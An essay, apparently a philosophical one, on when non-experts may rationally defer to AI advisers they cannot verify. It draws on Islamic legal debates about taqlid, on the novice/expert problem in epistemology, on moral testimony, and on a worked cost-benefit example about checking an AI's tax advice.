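# When It Is Rational for Non-Experts to Defer to AI They Cannot Check

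## The layperson's problem in Islamic law, in philosophy and with AI

Deference to an AI adviser means believing or acting on an AI system's answer because the system gave it. Suppose a patient who takes a daily medicine wants to add a second one for a cold, and asks an AI system whether she can take them together. It says yes and explains in two sentences how the liver breaks down each drug. She understands every word but can't tell whether the answer is right. She may still have good reason to act on it or not to, but because she knows too little about the drugs, that reason must come from what she knows about the adviser. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this problem to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

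"Cannot check" here means only that the patient lacks the competence to assess the content of the answer. She cannot tell whether the sentences about the liver are true or, if they are, whether they support the answer "yes". Goldman calls such statements esoteric for the novice. She may not know the technical vocabulary, or she may understand a statement and still be unable to assess it. AI systems write fluent, plain prose, so a layperson will often understand an answer without being able to judge it. Looking the pair up in a printed drug guide would not change the patient's position much, because she would then be relying on the guide's editors.

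She can still find out facts about the adviser, such as which company built the system, whether that company earns money from either medicine, and whether the pharmacist down the road gives the same answer. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe what he hears. If he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded, he loses that reason, even though he has learned nothing new about the cars that went by.

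Many people are now in the patient's position. OpenAI (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, reported by 404 Media in November 2026, found that 68% had asked AI for advice. The systems are strong but uneven. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The next month the research group Epoch AI (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task taken from its work. A patient can infer little from either result about how well a system handles drug interactions.

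### Following a scholar without the proof

Islamic jurists have argued over a problem much like hers for roughly a thousand years. A Muslim who wants to live by God's law has to know what it requires, and working out most of the details takes long training in scripture, in the reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds, and in methods of inference. A jurist qualified to derive rulings from these sources is a mujtahid, and deriving them is called ijtihad. Taqlid is following a scholar's ruling without knowing its proof, and a person who does this is a muqallid. A jurist who answers people's legal questions is a mufti, and the answer is a fatwa. Writers on legal theory often treat the mufti and the mujtahid as the same person, though in practice jurists of lower rank also give fatwas. In the medicines case, the AI system is in the mufti's position and the patient is in the muqallid's.

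Sunni writers often use "taqlid" as a term of blame. The Sunni jurist al-Alwani, in *Taqlid and Ijtihad*, derives the word from a root meaning to twist or twine, which gave Arabic a word for putting on a necklace or putting a rope round a camel's neck. He collects condemnations from early authorities, including one who saw no difference between a person who practises taqlid and an animal being led. Al-Shafi'i, the founder of one of the four Sunni schools of law, compared a person who seeks knowledge without proof to a man gathering firewood at night who picks up a snake, mistaking it for a branch. The comparison suits an adviser that is usually right, because most of what the man picks up is wood, but he cannot tell which piece is a snake.

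Al-Alwani also reproduces an argument by the early scholar al-Muzani against judges who rule by taqlid. A judge who has proof for his ruling is not practising taqlid. If he has no proof but says his teacher would not have ruled without it, then by the same reasoning he should prefer his teacher's teacher, and so on back to the Prophet and his companions. He might reply that his teacher knew more than those earlier scholars, having added their knowledge to his own. But then the judge, who has added his teacher's knowledge to his own, knows more still and should follow himself. This last step works only against someone with learning of his own to add, so it does not apply to a farmer who has never studied law.

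Even critics of taqlid allow it for people like the farmer. Al-Alwani reports a near-consensus that the unlearned must ask the learned. Jurists base this duty on a Qur'anic verse, "ask the people of remembrance", and on a saying of the Prophet that the cure for ignorance is to ask. In the story behind the saying, a man with a head wound asked his companions whether he could perform a dry purification instead of washing. They said no, so he washed, and he died. The Prophet blamed the companions for answering without knowledge. Al-Shithri, a modern writer on the duty to ask, quotes the medieval jurist al-Shatibi as saying that a muqallid who meets a religious question has no choice but to ask about it.

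The Sunni dispute is therefore partly about a word. Some scholars refuse to call a layperson's reliance on a scholar taqlid and call it "following" instead, because a scholar who answers presumably has evidence. According to al-Alwani, most scholars went further and held that the questioner must ask for the proof and the scholar must mention it. But scholars also disagreed about whether laypeople may rely on them at all. Theologians of the Baghdad branch of the Mu'tazila, a rationalist school, rejected taqlid in law altogether. Mohammad Fadel, in *Istafti Qalbaka wa in Aftāka al-Nāsu wa Aftūka*, a study of the muqallid's duties, gives the standard reply that if everyone had to become a mujtahid, nobody would be left to cultivate the soil. Ibn Taymiyya, whom al-Alwani quotes with approval, held that those who can do ijtihad may do it and those who cannot may follow. He also allowed a scholar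 to follow when time is short or the evidence conflicts, much as a person who finds no water may purify himself without it. Contemporary Salafis, who want Muslims to go to scripture themselves, broadly reject everyday reliance on scholars.

In Twelver Shi'i usage the word carries no blame. *Islamic Laws*, the English version of the legal handbook of Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, a leading jurist in Najaf in Iraq, says that outside the law's indisputable parts, every adult can meet its requirements by being a mujtahid, following one, or taking precaution. Taking precaution means acting so that one's duty is met whichever opinion is right. If some jurists forbid an act and others allow it, a cautious person avoids it. Hardly anyone can live like that, so most people follow a mujtahid. Sistani requires them to follow the most learned living jurist where they know that jurists differ on matters they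 commonly meet.

The reasoning behind this rule also applies outside religion. Bhojani and Clarke's interview study of a Shi'i community in Britain, *Religious Authority beyond Domination and Discipline* (2023), reports that Sistani's lectures to advanced students treat taqlid as one instance of a general practice, in which people who do not know turn to people who do. His examples are an engineer and a man who appraises crops, and other writers constantly use the doctor. On this view, reason obliges the layperson to follow the jurist just as it obliges her to take an engineer's advice about a wall. The medicines case is therefore close to the jurists' own comparison.

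An article at Iqra Online sets out objections to comparing jurists with physicians. One is that physicians take questions from patients and explain the illness and the drugs, while jurists and their followers have no such habit of questioning. An AI adviser resembles the physician in this respect, since users can keep asking it for reasons.

### The novice/expert problem

A muqallid may not judge the ruling but still has to choose a scholar. Fadel takes up a remark by the historian of Islamic law Bernard Weiss that finding a qualified one is itself a kind of ijtihad, because the layperson has to reach a sound opinion about who is fit to interpret the law for him. Fadel thinks the classical theorists badly under-explained this task. They required muqallids to find trustworthy scholars but did not say how a person without learning could recognise one. Philosophers have worked on this gap as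 the novice/expert problem, the problem of how a person without expertise can justifiably decide which claimed expert to believe.

Goldman's paper gave the problem its usual form in response to two earlier positions. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley had argued that hearers need no special evidence about a speaker, since anyone's assertion already gives some reason to believe it. Goldman agrees with Hardwig that the layperson lacks the expert's reasons, but replies that she may have her own reasons to think the expert has good ones. Against Burge and Foley, he points out that a default right to believe people doesn't help a hearer choose between two who contradict each other, so she has to find something that favours one.

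Scientists assessing a colleague start by checking how far the colleague agrees with their own views of the subject. A novice cannot do this, because she has no views in the field, or none she trusts enough to use. Goldman also sets aside the option of becoming an expert, since most people lack the time, money or ability to do so before they have to decide. Ibn Taymiyya makes the same assumption about the unlearned. The patient could in principle study pharmacology, but not in time to decide tonight. The novice must therefore rely on evidence about the experts, and Goldman lists five sources of it.

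- The contending experts offer arguments for their own views and against their rivals', and the novice may hear some of them.
- Other experts may agree with one side or the other.
- Meta-experts, people competent to judge who is an expert in the field, may have appraised the contenders, and degrees and licences record such appraisals.
- An expert may have interests or biases that bear on the question.
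- Each expert has a track record of earlier answers, some of which the novice may be able to score.

He does not claim the list is complete. He suspects that track records are the best of the five sources when a novice can get them, and he calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed" because novices are often badly placed but not always helpless. All five sources were designed for judging human experts, who train under others, hold posts, take fees and acquire reputations. For each source, it is an open question whether an AI system offers the same evidence or something that only looks like it.

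Thomas Grundmann, in a later chapter also titled *Experts*, separates two tasks that people tend to confuse in everyday talk. The patient with a single answer on her screen needs to know whether its source is any good. If her pharmacist then tells her not to combine the medicines, she needs to know which of the two sources is better. Goldman's paper is mostly about the second task, which is also the hardest one for the muqallid, who faces it when he learns that qualified scholars disagree.

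An adviser need not be an expert to be worth believing. Grundmann describes a man named Max who can do no advanced mathematics but whose mathematical beliefs are almost always true, because a friend who is a world-famous mathematician answers all his questions. Grundmann denies that Max is an expert, because an expert has to reason well from evidence and Max only repeats what he hears. People will disagree about whether the same is true of AI systems, and the term "AI adviser" leaves that question open. The dispute matters less to a patient than it may seem, since Max would be a good person to ask as long as his friend kept answering.

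Recognising a good adviser also does not settle how much to defer to it. Grundmann separates the questions of what an expert is, how laypeople can identify one, and how much weight they should give to what the expert tells them. Suppose the patient is satisfied that the system is excellent on drug interactions, but she also remembers a bad night after taking a similar cold remedy two years ago. She still has to decide whether that memory counts for anything once the system has given its verdict, or whether the verdict should replace her own reasons entirely, a view that philosophers call preemption. The classical picture of taqlid leans towards replacement, at least as to the jurist's reasoning. Fadel describes the muqallid as following the jurist's opinion without affirming or rejecting the argument behind it.

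### Doing one's duty and believing the truth

The legal model is limited by the purpose of a fatwa, which is to guide what a person does. A person who follows a fatwa properly has done what God asks of her. Goldman, by contrast, asks when a novice is justified in believing something. Both approaches allow for honest error but treat it differently.

In Islamic law, the clearest statement is al-Ghazali's, from around 1100. Fadel reports that al-Ghazali compared the muqallid, a layperson who follows a jurist's ruling, to a judge who hears upright witnesses. The judge must rule on their testimony even though they may be lying, because the consensus of the Muslim community requires it, and al-Ghazali held that this consensus cannot err. The same consensus requires the layperson to follow a mujtahid, a jurist qualified to derive rulings independently. On this account, taqlid (following a jurist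 in this way) is a procedure for meeting one's obligations, and the layperson can be certain that the procedure is legitimate even when it yields a wrong ruling.

An accountant whom Bhojani and Clarke interviewed had experienced this. His firm wanted to buy a building with a bar and nightclub on the ground floor and student rooms above. Alcohol is forbidden, so he asked the local scholar, who thought he could invest because the firm would only collect rent. Some years later he heard in a lecture or sermon that money derived even indirectly from a forbidden activity is itself illicit. The firm had reinvested its profits all along, and he feared that the whole portfolio was now tainted for him. A new local scholar thought he would have to undo the purchase somehow, and telephoned Sistani's office in Britain. The office replied that the accountant had followed the advice he received at the time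 and didn't need to do anything. Neither the accountant nor the scholar fully understood why. The scholar asked again and got the same reply, and the accountant moved on.

The patient has no such office to call. If the two medicines interact, they will do so however carefully she chose her adviser. The muqallid can also be harmed despite acting in good faith. Fadel notes that a person who relies in good faith on a false mujtahid commits no sin but may still suffer regret or lose money. But the accountant mainly risked his standing before God, which good faith was enough to protect, while the patient mainly risks her health.

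Al-Ghazali's argument does not simply carry over to AI, because it depends on an infallible source that commands the procedure, and no such source commands people to consult AI systems. Sistani's argument applies more easily, because it depends only on the general good sense of asking people who know. But the adviser must know, and a billion users are evidence that people habitually ask AI, not that AI meets this condition.

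The handbook's definitions support the distinction between action and belief. In one ruling *Islamic Laws* defines following a jurist as acting on his instructions, and in another it defines taqlid as undertaking to follow his fatwas, even if one has not yet acted on any. Neither definition requires the follower to think that the jurist is right. The patient can also separate what she does from what she believes. She may skip the cold remedy tonight without believing that the combination is dangerous, because she would rather put up with a blocked nose than take the risk. She may also have decent grounds for believing the AI system's yes but find them too weak to justify taking a tablet.

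Bhojani and Clarke also distinguish an authority on a subject from an authority over a person, and this distinction applies to both settings. They use the legal scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl's example that deferring to a plumber is different from deferring to a police officer. A fatwa is like the plumber's advice, although they concede that the distinction is less clear when the expert's subject is God's commands. The AI system's answer about the medicines is also like the plumber's advice. The patient is free to ignore it, and if she follows it, she does so because she thinks it is probably right.

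## Which questions may be handed to an adviser

Jurists who permit taqlid permit it only for some questions. The first ruling in Sistani's *Islamic Laws* bars it in the fundamentals of religion, where a Muslim has to rely on his own insight and may not accept a belief merely because a learned person tells him it is true. But Sistani adds that someone who is certain of the right beliefs is still a Muslim, even if he never reasoned his way to them. He also exempts duties that nobody disputes, so a believer doesn't need a jurist to tell him that he must pray, though he may need one to tell him how to pray on a journey.

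The Sunni rule is similar. In *The Scope of Taqlid*, Al-Alwani argues that a person must answer questions such as whether God exists from his own knowledge and conviction, not by taqlid, which means relying on someone else's. He also sees taqlid as an allowance for people without access to the relevant texts, and he thinks the texts on these questions are available and clear to everyone. Some scholars allow taqlid even here, but he thinks they have no case. In his example, every Muslim must know that Islam forbids usury, but a layperson may follow scholars on what makes a particular transaction usurious, because that requires interpretation.

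The bar on taqlid in fundamentals was a problem for theologians because most believers cannot follow theological argument, and a strict reading would have made them unbelievers. The usual solution, as Fadel describes it, was to require only a general proof that even an unschooled Bedouin could grasp, and to leave the detailed proofs to theologians. The twelfth-century theologian Fakhr al-Din al-Razi rejected this distinction. He argued that a proof contains only the steps it needs, so it is no longer a proof if a step is removed, and anyone who accepts it takes the missing step on trust. Likewise, a user who accepts a long argument after reading an AI system's two-sentence summary is still deferring to the system, even if she thinks she has stopped.

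### Precaution

For everything else, a layperson who doesn't want to become a jurist or follow one can exercise precaution. He avoids any act that some jurists forbid and others allow, and performs any act that some consider obligatory and others only recommend. This requires him to know what the jurists hold, but not which of them is right.

Sometimes precaution requires two acts. A note in the handbook describes a person who is certain that he must pray but doesn't know whether he owes the traveller's shortened prayer or the full one, so he prays both. Precaution is impossible when one jurist requires an act and another forbids it.

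A jurist may also recommend precaution himself, and Sistani treats this differently depending on whether the jurist has also given a ruling. Suppose the most learned jurist gives no fatwa on whether worshippers must recite a complete second chapter of the Qur'an in their prayers, and says only that they should do so as a precaution. His followers must either comply or turn to the next most learned jurist, who may have a definite ruling. But if he rules that one wash in a large body of water purifies a vessel, and adds that three would be more cautious, his followers may stop at one.

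Users can read an AI system's caution as an addition to an answer or as a substitute for one. If the system tells a patient that she can combine her medicines and suggests that she might also ask a pharmacist, it has answered her question and the further check is optional. If it tells her only to ask a pharmacist, it hasn't answered her question. She should then ask a pharmacist or someone else, and shouldn't treat the reply as a yes with a routine caution attached.

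### Beliefs that depend on where one was born

Al-Ghazali's objection to taqlid, the acceptance of beliefs on authority, began in his youth. In his memoir (translated by Watt in *The Faith and Practice of Al-Ghazali*), he recalls noticing that Christian children always grew up to be Christians, Jewish children Jews and Muslim children Muslims. He had also heard the Prophet's saying that everyone is born with a sound nature and that parents then make the child a Jew, a Christian or a Magian. He lost confidence in inherited beliefs. Alhayyani (2024), in *Al-Ghazali on Taqlid, Ijtihad, and Forming Beliefs*, explains that a belief taken on authority is only as good as the authority, and that which authorities a child grows up with is a matter of luck. A person who is right because he followed his teachers would have been wrong, by the same method, if he had been born into a family of a different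 faith.

The argument does not show that any inherited belief is false, and it matters much more for some questions than for others. A person's upbringing has little effect on what she is told about a cold remedy, because a Christian pharmacist and a Muslim one will usually agree about it, but it may have a large effect on what she is told about borrowing at interest. AI adds another accident of this kind. Two neighbours who each consult whichever system came with their phone will hold different beliefs wherever the systems give different answers, and neither will have chosen the difference.

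Al-Ghazali thought that nobody could return to taqlid, or belief on authority, after noticing that he was practising it. But he also wrote that most people overrate their ability to tell truth from falsehood, and he wanted to keep them away from the philosophers' books as one keeps a poor swimmer off a slippery bank. Alhayyani quotes the historian Frank Griffel's summary that for ordinary people taqlid was "not only tolerated but welcomed", since independent thinking might lead them into unbelief. On Alhayyani's reading, al-Ghazali still wanted even the humblest believer to understand one basic argument for God's existence. Alhayyani finds the position elitist. The position also gives the people whose beliefs depend most on the luck of their upbringing the least means of correcting them.

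Al-Ghazali warned that some students of mathematics admire the precision of the philosophers' proofs, assume that the philosophers' other sciences are just as rigorous, and so adopt their unbelief as well. He answered that a person who excels in one art need not excel in another. Someone who reads that an AI system has proved a famous conjecture, and then trusts it with her tax return, makes the same mistake. Users have to decide question by question what to hand over.

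### Hardwig's case for dependence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that people who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with worse beliefs. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature contraction of the ventricles, but he has evidence for none of these. He can imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He infers from his losing struggle with first-year calculus that in some fields he might never be able to get it.

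Hardwig therefore proposes that a layperson also has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. This holds even if she cannot carry out the expert's inquiry, judge its results or understand them. People can still think independently about some subjects they choose, but he says that a person who tried to do so about every subject would hold "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" and therefore irrational beliefs.

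Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team examined more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted, and many of them would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes from this that a layperson may put objections to an expert but must let the expert judge them, and may have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still seems good to her. A patient whose doctors disagree should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on his condition. Hardwig makes one important exception, for experts who have an interest in the outcome, are lying, or are covering for colleagues. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer to them. Where even the best experts disagree, he thinks she must suspend belief or, if she can't, settle the matter on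 some basis that isn't rational. Sistani's cautious layman has another option, which is to choose what to do without choosing what to believe.

The argument works only if the adviser's opinion comes from sustained inquiry that makes error less likely, which is how Hardwig understands expertise. It doesn't give people a reason to defer to a source on one subject merely because the source knows more than they do about another.

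The rule also changes for people who can judge the answer. Fadel reports that a mujtahid could not ordinarily rely on another mujtahid's conclusion. The jurist al-Qarafi wanted a mujtahid to reconsider even his own earlier rulings when a question came up again. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* likewise defends thinking for oneself as an ideal for those who serve as experts, while accepting that inquiry is a social enterprise. So a pharmacist who puts the patient's question to an AI system should examine the reasons in its answer, because she can and because her customers rely on her to do so.

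### Taking moral views on trust

Hardwig confines his argument to propositions for which there is evidence. Many philosophers who accept deference about drugs or quarks think moral questions are different. *A plea for moral deference* collects their descriptions of moral deference, including "off-putting" and "fishy". In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Alison Hills (2009) gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking further, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills holds that an adult who can think about moral questions has strong reasons to do so, and that refusing is unacceptable.

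If the friend is right, Eleanor now has a true belief but does not know why it is true. For Hills, moral understanding consists of the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions, and Eleanor has acquired none of these. She could not say whether the reasons against meat also count against leather. Her action may also lack moral worth. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* sets out a Kantian version of this worry, in which morality requires people to act from duty, and giving up meat because a friend said so is a different motive. Hills and Sarah McGrath both argue, without relying on Kant, that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action.

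McGrath raises a further puzzle about moral deference. People readily defer to others about deep and unobvious scientific facts. If there were moral facts of that sort, some people would presumably be better at finding them, and deferring to them should seem no odder than deferring to a geographer. Yet it does seem odder, and some philosophers take this as evidence that there are no such moral facts.

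Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that moral deference is no more troubling than deference on other matters. She points out that people often ask for moral advice. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's parents, who have less money than Tom's, have offered to pay for a little under half of it. The couple know that Tom's parents would gladly pay more, but wonder whether it would be fair to ask them. They ask a friend because their own interest might distort their view of what is fair. Other people ask for moral advice because a friend is better at telling, say, teasing from bullying. A doctor might show a colleague an X-ray for the same reasons, if the patient is a friend of hers or she hasn't read many X-rays of that type.

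Sliwa argues that testimony is not the problem in the cases that seem disturbing. In one, Sam stands by a lake where a child is drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask whether he should save the child. The friend says yes and Sam saves the child. She thinks Sam's ignorance disturbs people, because he shouldn't have needed to ask.

The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) takes a middle position. It accepts that testimony gives knowledge at best, not understanding, but denies that people would therefore do better to ignore reliable advice. This seems right, because if Eleanor ignored her friend, she would lose the knowledge and still lack the understanding. Advice may also improve her judgement over time, as Sliwa suggests it does for a trainee learning to read X-rays. This improvement matters more if, as *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right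 from Wrong* argues, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong.

Tom and Sara already accept that they should be fair, and ask only whether this request would be fair. Sliwa considers the worry that her easy cases all involve applying a norm the person already accepts, but doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between learning to apply a norm and accepting a new one. Al-Alwani draws his line at about that point. He holds that a Muslim must know for himself that usury is wrong but may ask whether a given loan is usurious. Sam resembles a believer who asks a jurist whether he has to pray. Even if the line is blurred, it is a reasonable guide for people who put moral questions to an AI system. A user who asks how a principle she holds applies to her case gives up little, provided the system does not just tell her what she wants to hear. She gives up more if she asks it which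 principles to hold.

### What a check is worth

With most factual questions, the user mainly cares about what happens if the answer is wrong, and she can often estimate that. Al-Ghazali did so in an argument against a sect whose members referred hard questions to an Imam they considered infallible. Suppose a traveller does not know which way to face for prayer. If he set out for the Imam's city to ask, he would miss the time for prayer. That would be worse than using his own judgement and facing the wrong way, because his prayer would still count, so he should use his own judgement.

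The same comparison helps with an objection that Alhayyani raises. He reads al-Ghazali as recommending "justified taqlid", in which a layperson learns enough about a field to know whom to follow and then follows them. But she could always investigate further, looking up a doctor's degrees, then his surgical record, then his reputation among other doctors, and it isn't clear when she may stop. One answer is that she may stop when the next check would take more trouble than it is likely to spare her.

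Suppose a woman wants to sell her flat and asks an AI system whether she has lived there long enough to qualify for a tax exemption worth $22,000. It says she has.

She should first ask whether she can easily check part of the answer. She knows when she moved in, and she can find the required period on the tax office's website in five minutes. But she cannot judge whether the two months when she let the flat to a tenant count towards it. Many other answers also have a part that is easy to check. A user can compare a quotation with the book it came from or add up a column of figures, and a program can check a formal mathematical proof. Such checks reduce how much the user has to take on trust, but they don't remove the need for trust.

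Next she should look for an option that is safe whichever answer is right. If she waits another six months, she will qualify on any reading of the rule, but waiting will cost her $2,000 in mortgage payments and bills.

Then she should work out what an error would cost. If the system is wrong and she sells now, she loses the $22,000 exemption but avoids the $2,000 cost of waiting, so she ends up $20,000 worse off than if she had waited. If there is a 1% chance that the system is wrong, her expected loss from selling now is 1% of $20,000, or $200. Her expected loss from waiting is $1,980, because there is a 99% chance that she would spend the $2,000 for nothing, so selling now is the better choice.

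A tax adviser offers to look at her case for $100, and would catch 80% of errors of this kind in time. The check saves her 80% of $200 on average, which is $160, so it is worth buying and leaves her $60 ahead. In general, if *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of errors that the check catches and *c* the price of the check, it is worth buying when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

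The result flips easily, as these variations on her case show.

| Case | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Errors caught | Average saving | Net of the $100 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1% | $20,000 | 80% | $160 | +$60 |
| Lower stakes | 1% | $5,000 | 80% | $40 | −$60 |
| Weaker check | 1% | $20,000 | 30% | $60 | −$40 |
| More accurate AI system | 0.5% | $20,000 | 80% | $80 | −$20 |

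With the other figures unchanged, the check stops being worth $100 when the loss falls below $12,500 or when the adviser catches fewer than half of the errors. False alarms also reduce its value. If the adviser wrongly tells 4% of the sellers who do qualify to wait, each of them wastes $2,000. This lowers the average value of the check by about $79, turning the $60 gain into a $19 loss.

The seller probably doesn't know that the chance of error is exactly 1%, but a rough estimate can be enough. If we ignore false alarms, she should sell without a check if she puts the chance below about 0.6%, wait without paying the adviser if she puts it above about 32%, and buy the check if she puts it in between. A rough idea of the system's reliability is enough to place her in that middle range, unless the chance of error is close to either threshold.

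Averages can also understate how bad a large but unlikely loss is. A 1% chance of losing $20,000 averages out to a loss of $200, but for someone whose savings come to $20,000 it is much worse than a certain loss of $200. She may sensibly pay more than $160 for the check, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. Harm to health is even harder to put a price on. But the patient with the cold can ask her pharmacist for free, or skip the remedy if the pharmacy is closed. She loses so little either way that she can decide without knowing how often the system is wrong.

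## Establishing that the adviser is qualified

Once a layperson decides to defer on a question, she has to find someone competent to answer it. Goldman distinguishes real experts, who know many truths in a field and can use them to answer new questions, from reputed experts, who are widely believed to be experts whether or not they are. The patient with the two medicines wants a real expert, but what she can observe is mostly reputation. Jurists and philosophers disagree about when she may infer expertise from reputation.

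### Public reputation

According to Fadel, most Sunni legal theorists let a layperson infer that a man is qualified to give fatwas if he gives them openly, people seek them out and generally accept them, and nobody challenges his credentials. A newcomer could establish all this in an afternoon without testing the man's knowledge of the law.

The theorists did not explain why these facts are good evidence, so Fadel suggests a reason. If many people have dealt with a man for a long time and each has separately come to think well of him, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. He compares this to *tawatur*, the principle that a report is reliable when many people have passed it on independently. The comparison works only if people watch the man and form their own opinions, and Fadel accepts that without such monitoring, a man's public standing would not justify trusting him.

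A mufti's reputation is a better reason for trusting his character than his competence. His neighbours can see whether he pays his debts, but they lack the expertise to judge whether he has drawn the right rule from a difficult text. The eleventh-century theologian al-Juwayni, the one dissenter among the writers whom Fadel surveys, held that reputation cannot settle whether someone is a mujtahid, however many people testify to it. He proposed that the layperson ask the man himself. On Fadel's reading, this is less naive than it sounds, because at first she has nothing better to go on, and she will learn from later dealings whether he deserved her trust. Asking is less useful with an AI system, because a patient who cannot check its answers about pharmacology cannot check its claim to be competent in pharmacology either.

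The most useful public fact is that nobody has challenged the man. In a town with several trained jurists, a pretender who gives fatwas in the mosque risks having one of them hear him and object. A layperson who hears no objection is relying on those jurists' judgement, perhaps without realising it. If the town has no other jurists, or if they are afraid of the man's patron, the lack of objections is no evidence of his learning.

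### Sistani's three routes

Sistani makes this reliance on experts explicit. The third ruling in *Islamic Laws* gives three ways to identify a mujtahid, or the most learned one:

- The person is certain himself, for example because he is a scholar and can tell.
- Two learned and upright people who can recognise a mujtahid confirm it, and no two others of the same standing disagree. Sistani adds that even one expert is enough if the person trusts him.
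- The person reaches confidence by rational means. Sistani's example is a group of competent scholars whose statements convince him.

A layperson cannot use the scholar's certainty, and the two witnesses must be learned. Only the last route allows other evidence, and even there Sistani's example is the testimony of scholars. *A Code of Practice For Muslims in the West*, a guide to his rulings, is stricter. It requires a Muslim looking for the most learned jurist to ask people who know enough jurisprudence, and forbids asking anyone who doesn't.

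Sistani also restricts whom a layperson may follow. The jurist must be male, adult, sane, a Twelver Shi'i, of legitimate birth, living and upright. Sanity and adulthood clearly bear on competence, and uprightness bears on honesty. Being alive does not make a jurist more competent, and Sistani requires a follower whose jurist has died to keep following him if he was more learned than the living jurists and their rulings differ from his. Sect is a mixed case. Twelver jurists derive law partly from the sayings of their Imams, so a very able jurist of another sect might still be answering a different question.

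Sex and birth do not affect a person's ability to derive law. If two learned and upright scholars testify that a woman is a mujtahid, and nobody contradicts them, she is one by Sistani's own test. She may act on her own conclusions, yet nobody else may follow her. This restriction concerns who may hold an office and is not evidence about what she knows. Buyers of AI systems also mix conditions of eligibility with conditions of competence. A hospital may have good reason to require a company to store patient records within the country, but doing so does not make the company's system better at pharmacology.

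### Brewer's regress

If only experts may say who is an expert, a layperson needs some way to recognise those experts. The legal scholar Scott Brewer raised this problem about courts, where jurors with no scientific training have to choose between scientists. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) sets out his argument. Jurors cannot assess the science. They can look for obvious logical errors, such as self-contradiction, but few of an expert's errors will be so easy to spot. They can watch how a witness behaves, but a persuasive manner has no particular connection with being right. The remaining option is to rely on credentials. A credential counts because a group of experts awarded it, so the juror has to know that the group is expert, and to know that she needs the word of a further group, and so on without end.

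Even a juror who accepts the experts' credentials may not be able to tell from them whom to believe. Dillon illustrates this with a slightly altered version of a case that reached the US Supreme Court. Bob, a 37-year-old chain smoker with a family history of lung cancer, has worked for 18 years as an electrician around PCBs, industrial chemicals used in transformers. He has lung cancer and blames the PCBs. Most scientists don't think that PCBs cause lung cancer in people, but Bob finds two tenured professors of medicine, both nationally recognised experts on PCBs, who think his claim is plausible. If the other side produces two equally eminent doctors who disagree, credentials can't help the juror choose. Brewer concludes that a non-expert choosing between sincere experts with similar credentials will on average do no better than a coin toss. Similarly, under Sistani's proviso, the word of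 two learned people that a man is a mujtahid no longer establishes that he is one if two others deny it.

Brewer also thinks that a correct verdict is illegitimate if the court had no rational way of reaching it. A court that tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light had been red would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept its verdicts. He wants judges to have scientific training. Dillon replies that no judge can master every science and proposes that courts employ their own scientists, but neither remedy is available to a patient with a cold.

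The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is much more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily judge whom to believe about global warming. She asks laypeople to assess scientists' expertise, honesty and willingness to answer to other scientists, and then to check whether the trustworthy ones agree. She ranks laypeople lowest in expertise, followed by people with a general science degree and then scientists with doctorates in other fields. A statistician judging the statistics in a climate paper ranks above other outsiders. Above all these outsiders come people with doctorates in the field, then those who regularly publish in it, then those whose work other experts cite and build on, and finally the field's leaders, such as Nobel prize winners. She marks down scientists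 who avoid peer review, refuse without good reason to share their data, or take their findings to the press before their colleagues have seen them.

Most readers could place a climate scientist on this ladder in ten minutes. But everyone above the bottom is there because other experts awarded the degree, accepted the papers or gave the prize. Anderson therefore relies on universities and journals to judge expertise well, and Brewer would ask how the layperson knows that they do. It is reasonable to think so in climate science, but it may not be in other fields. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically very doubtful, even though the profession valued credentials highly. Clark, in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, points out that the tobacco industry paid for research that looked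 like ordinary science and used it to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. She also warns that judging people by formal qualifications undervalues those who gained their expertise without a doctorate.

### Where the regress can stop

Dillon thinks the regress does little harm in practice, because people stop it at conventional markers such as advanced degrees, university posts and prestigious journals. People do stop there, but convention alone doesn't make a marker a good place to stop. Goldman has a better answer. He points out that some experts produce results that laypeople can see for themselves. A car owner who knows nothing about engines can see that a mechanic's repairs work. Once she has established that he is good, she can infer that the people he trained know similar things, and she can believe him when he recommends a mechanic in another town. The chain then rests on repairs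 she has seen work, so it needs no further expert. Longer chains are weaker because, as Goldman notes, some experts are poor teachers and some are lax about whom they certify.

Public reputation can therefore stop the regress if it is based on results of this kind, or on the judgment of experts who would have objected to a fraud. If people are only repeating what they have heard, the regress continues unnoticed, because each of them assumes that someone else has checked.

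The layperson does not have to be sure of every link. Suppose half of the medicine apps in a store are reliable, and a certifier approves 90% of the reliable ones and 20% of the unreliable ones. An app with its approval then has an 82% chance of being reliable:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

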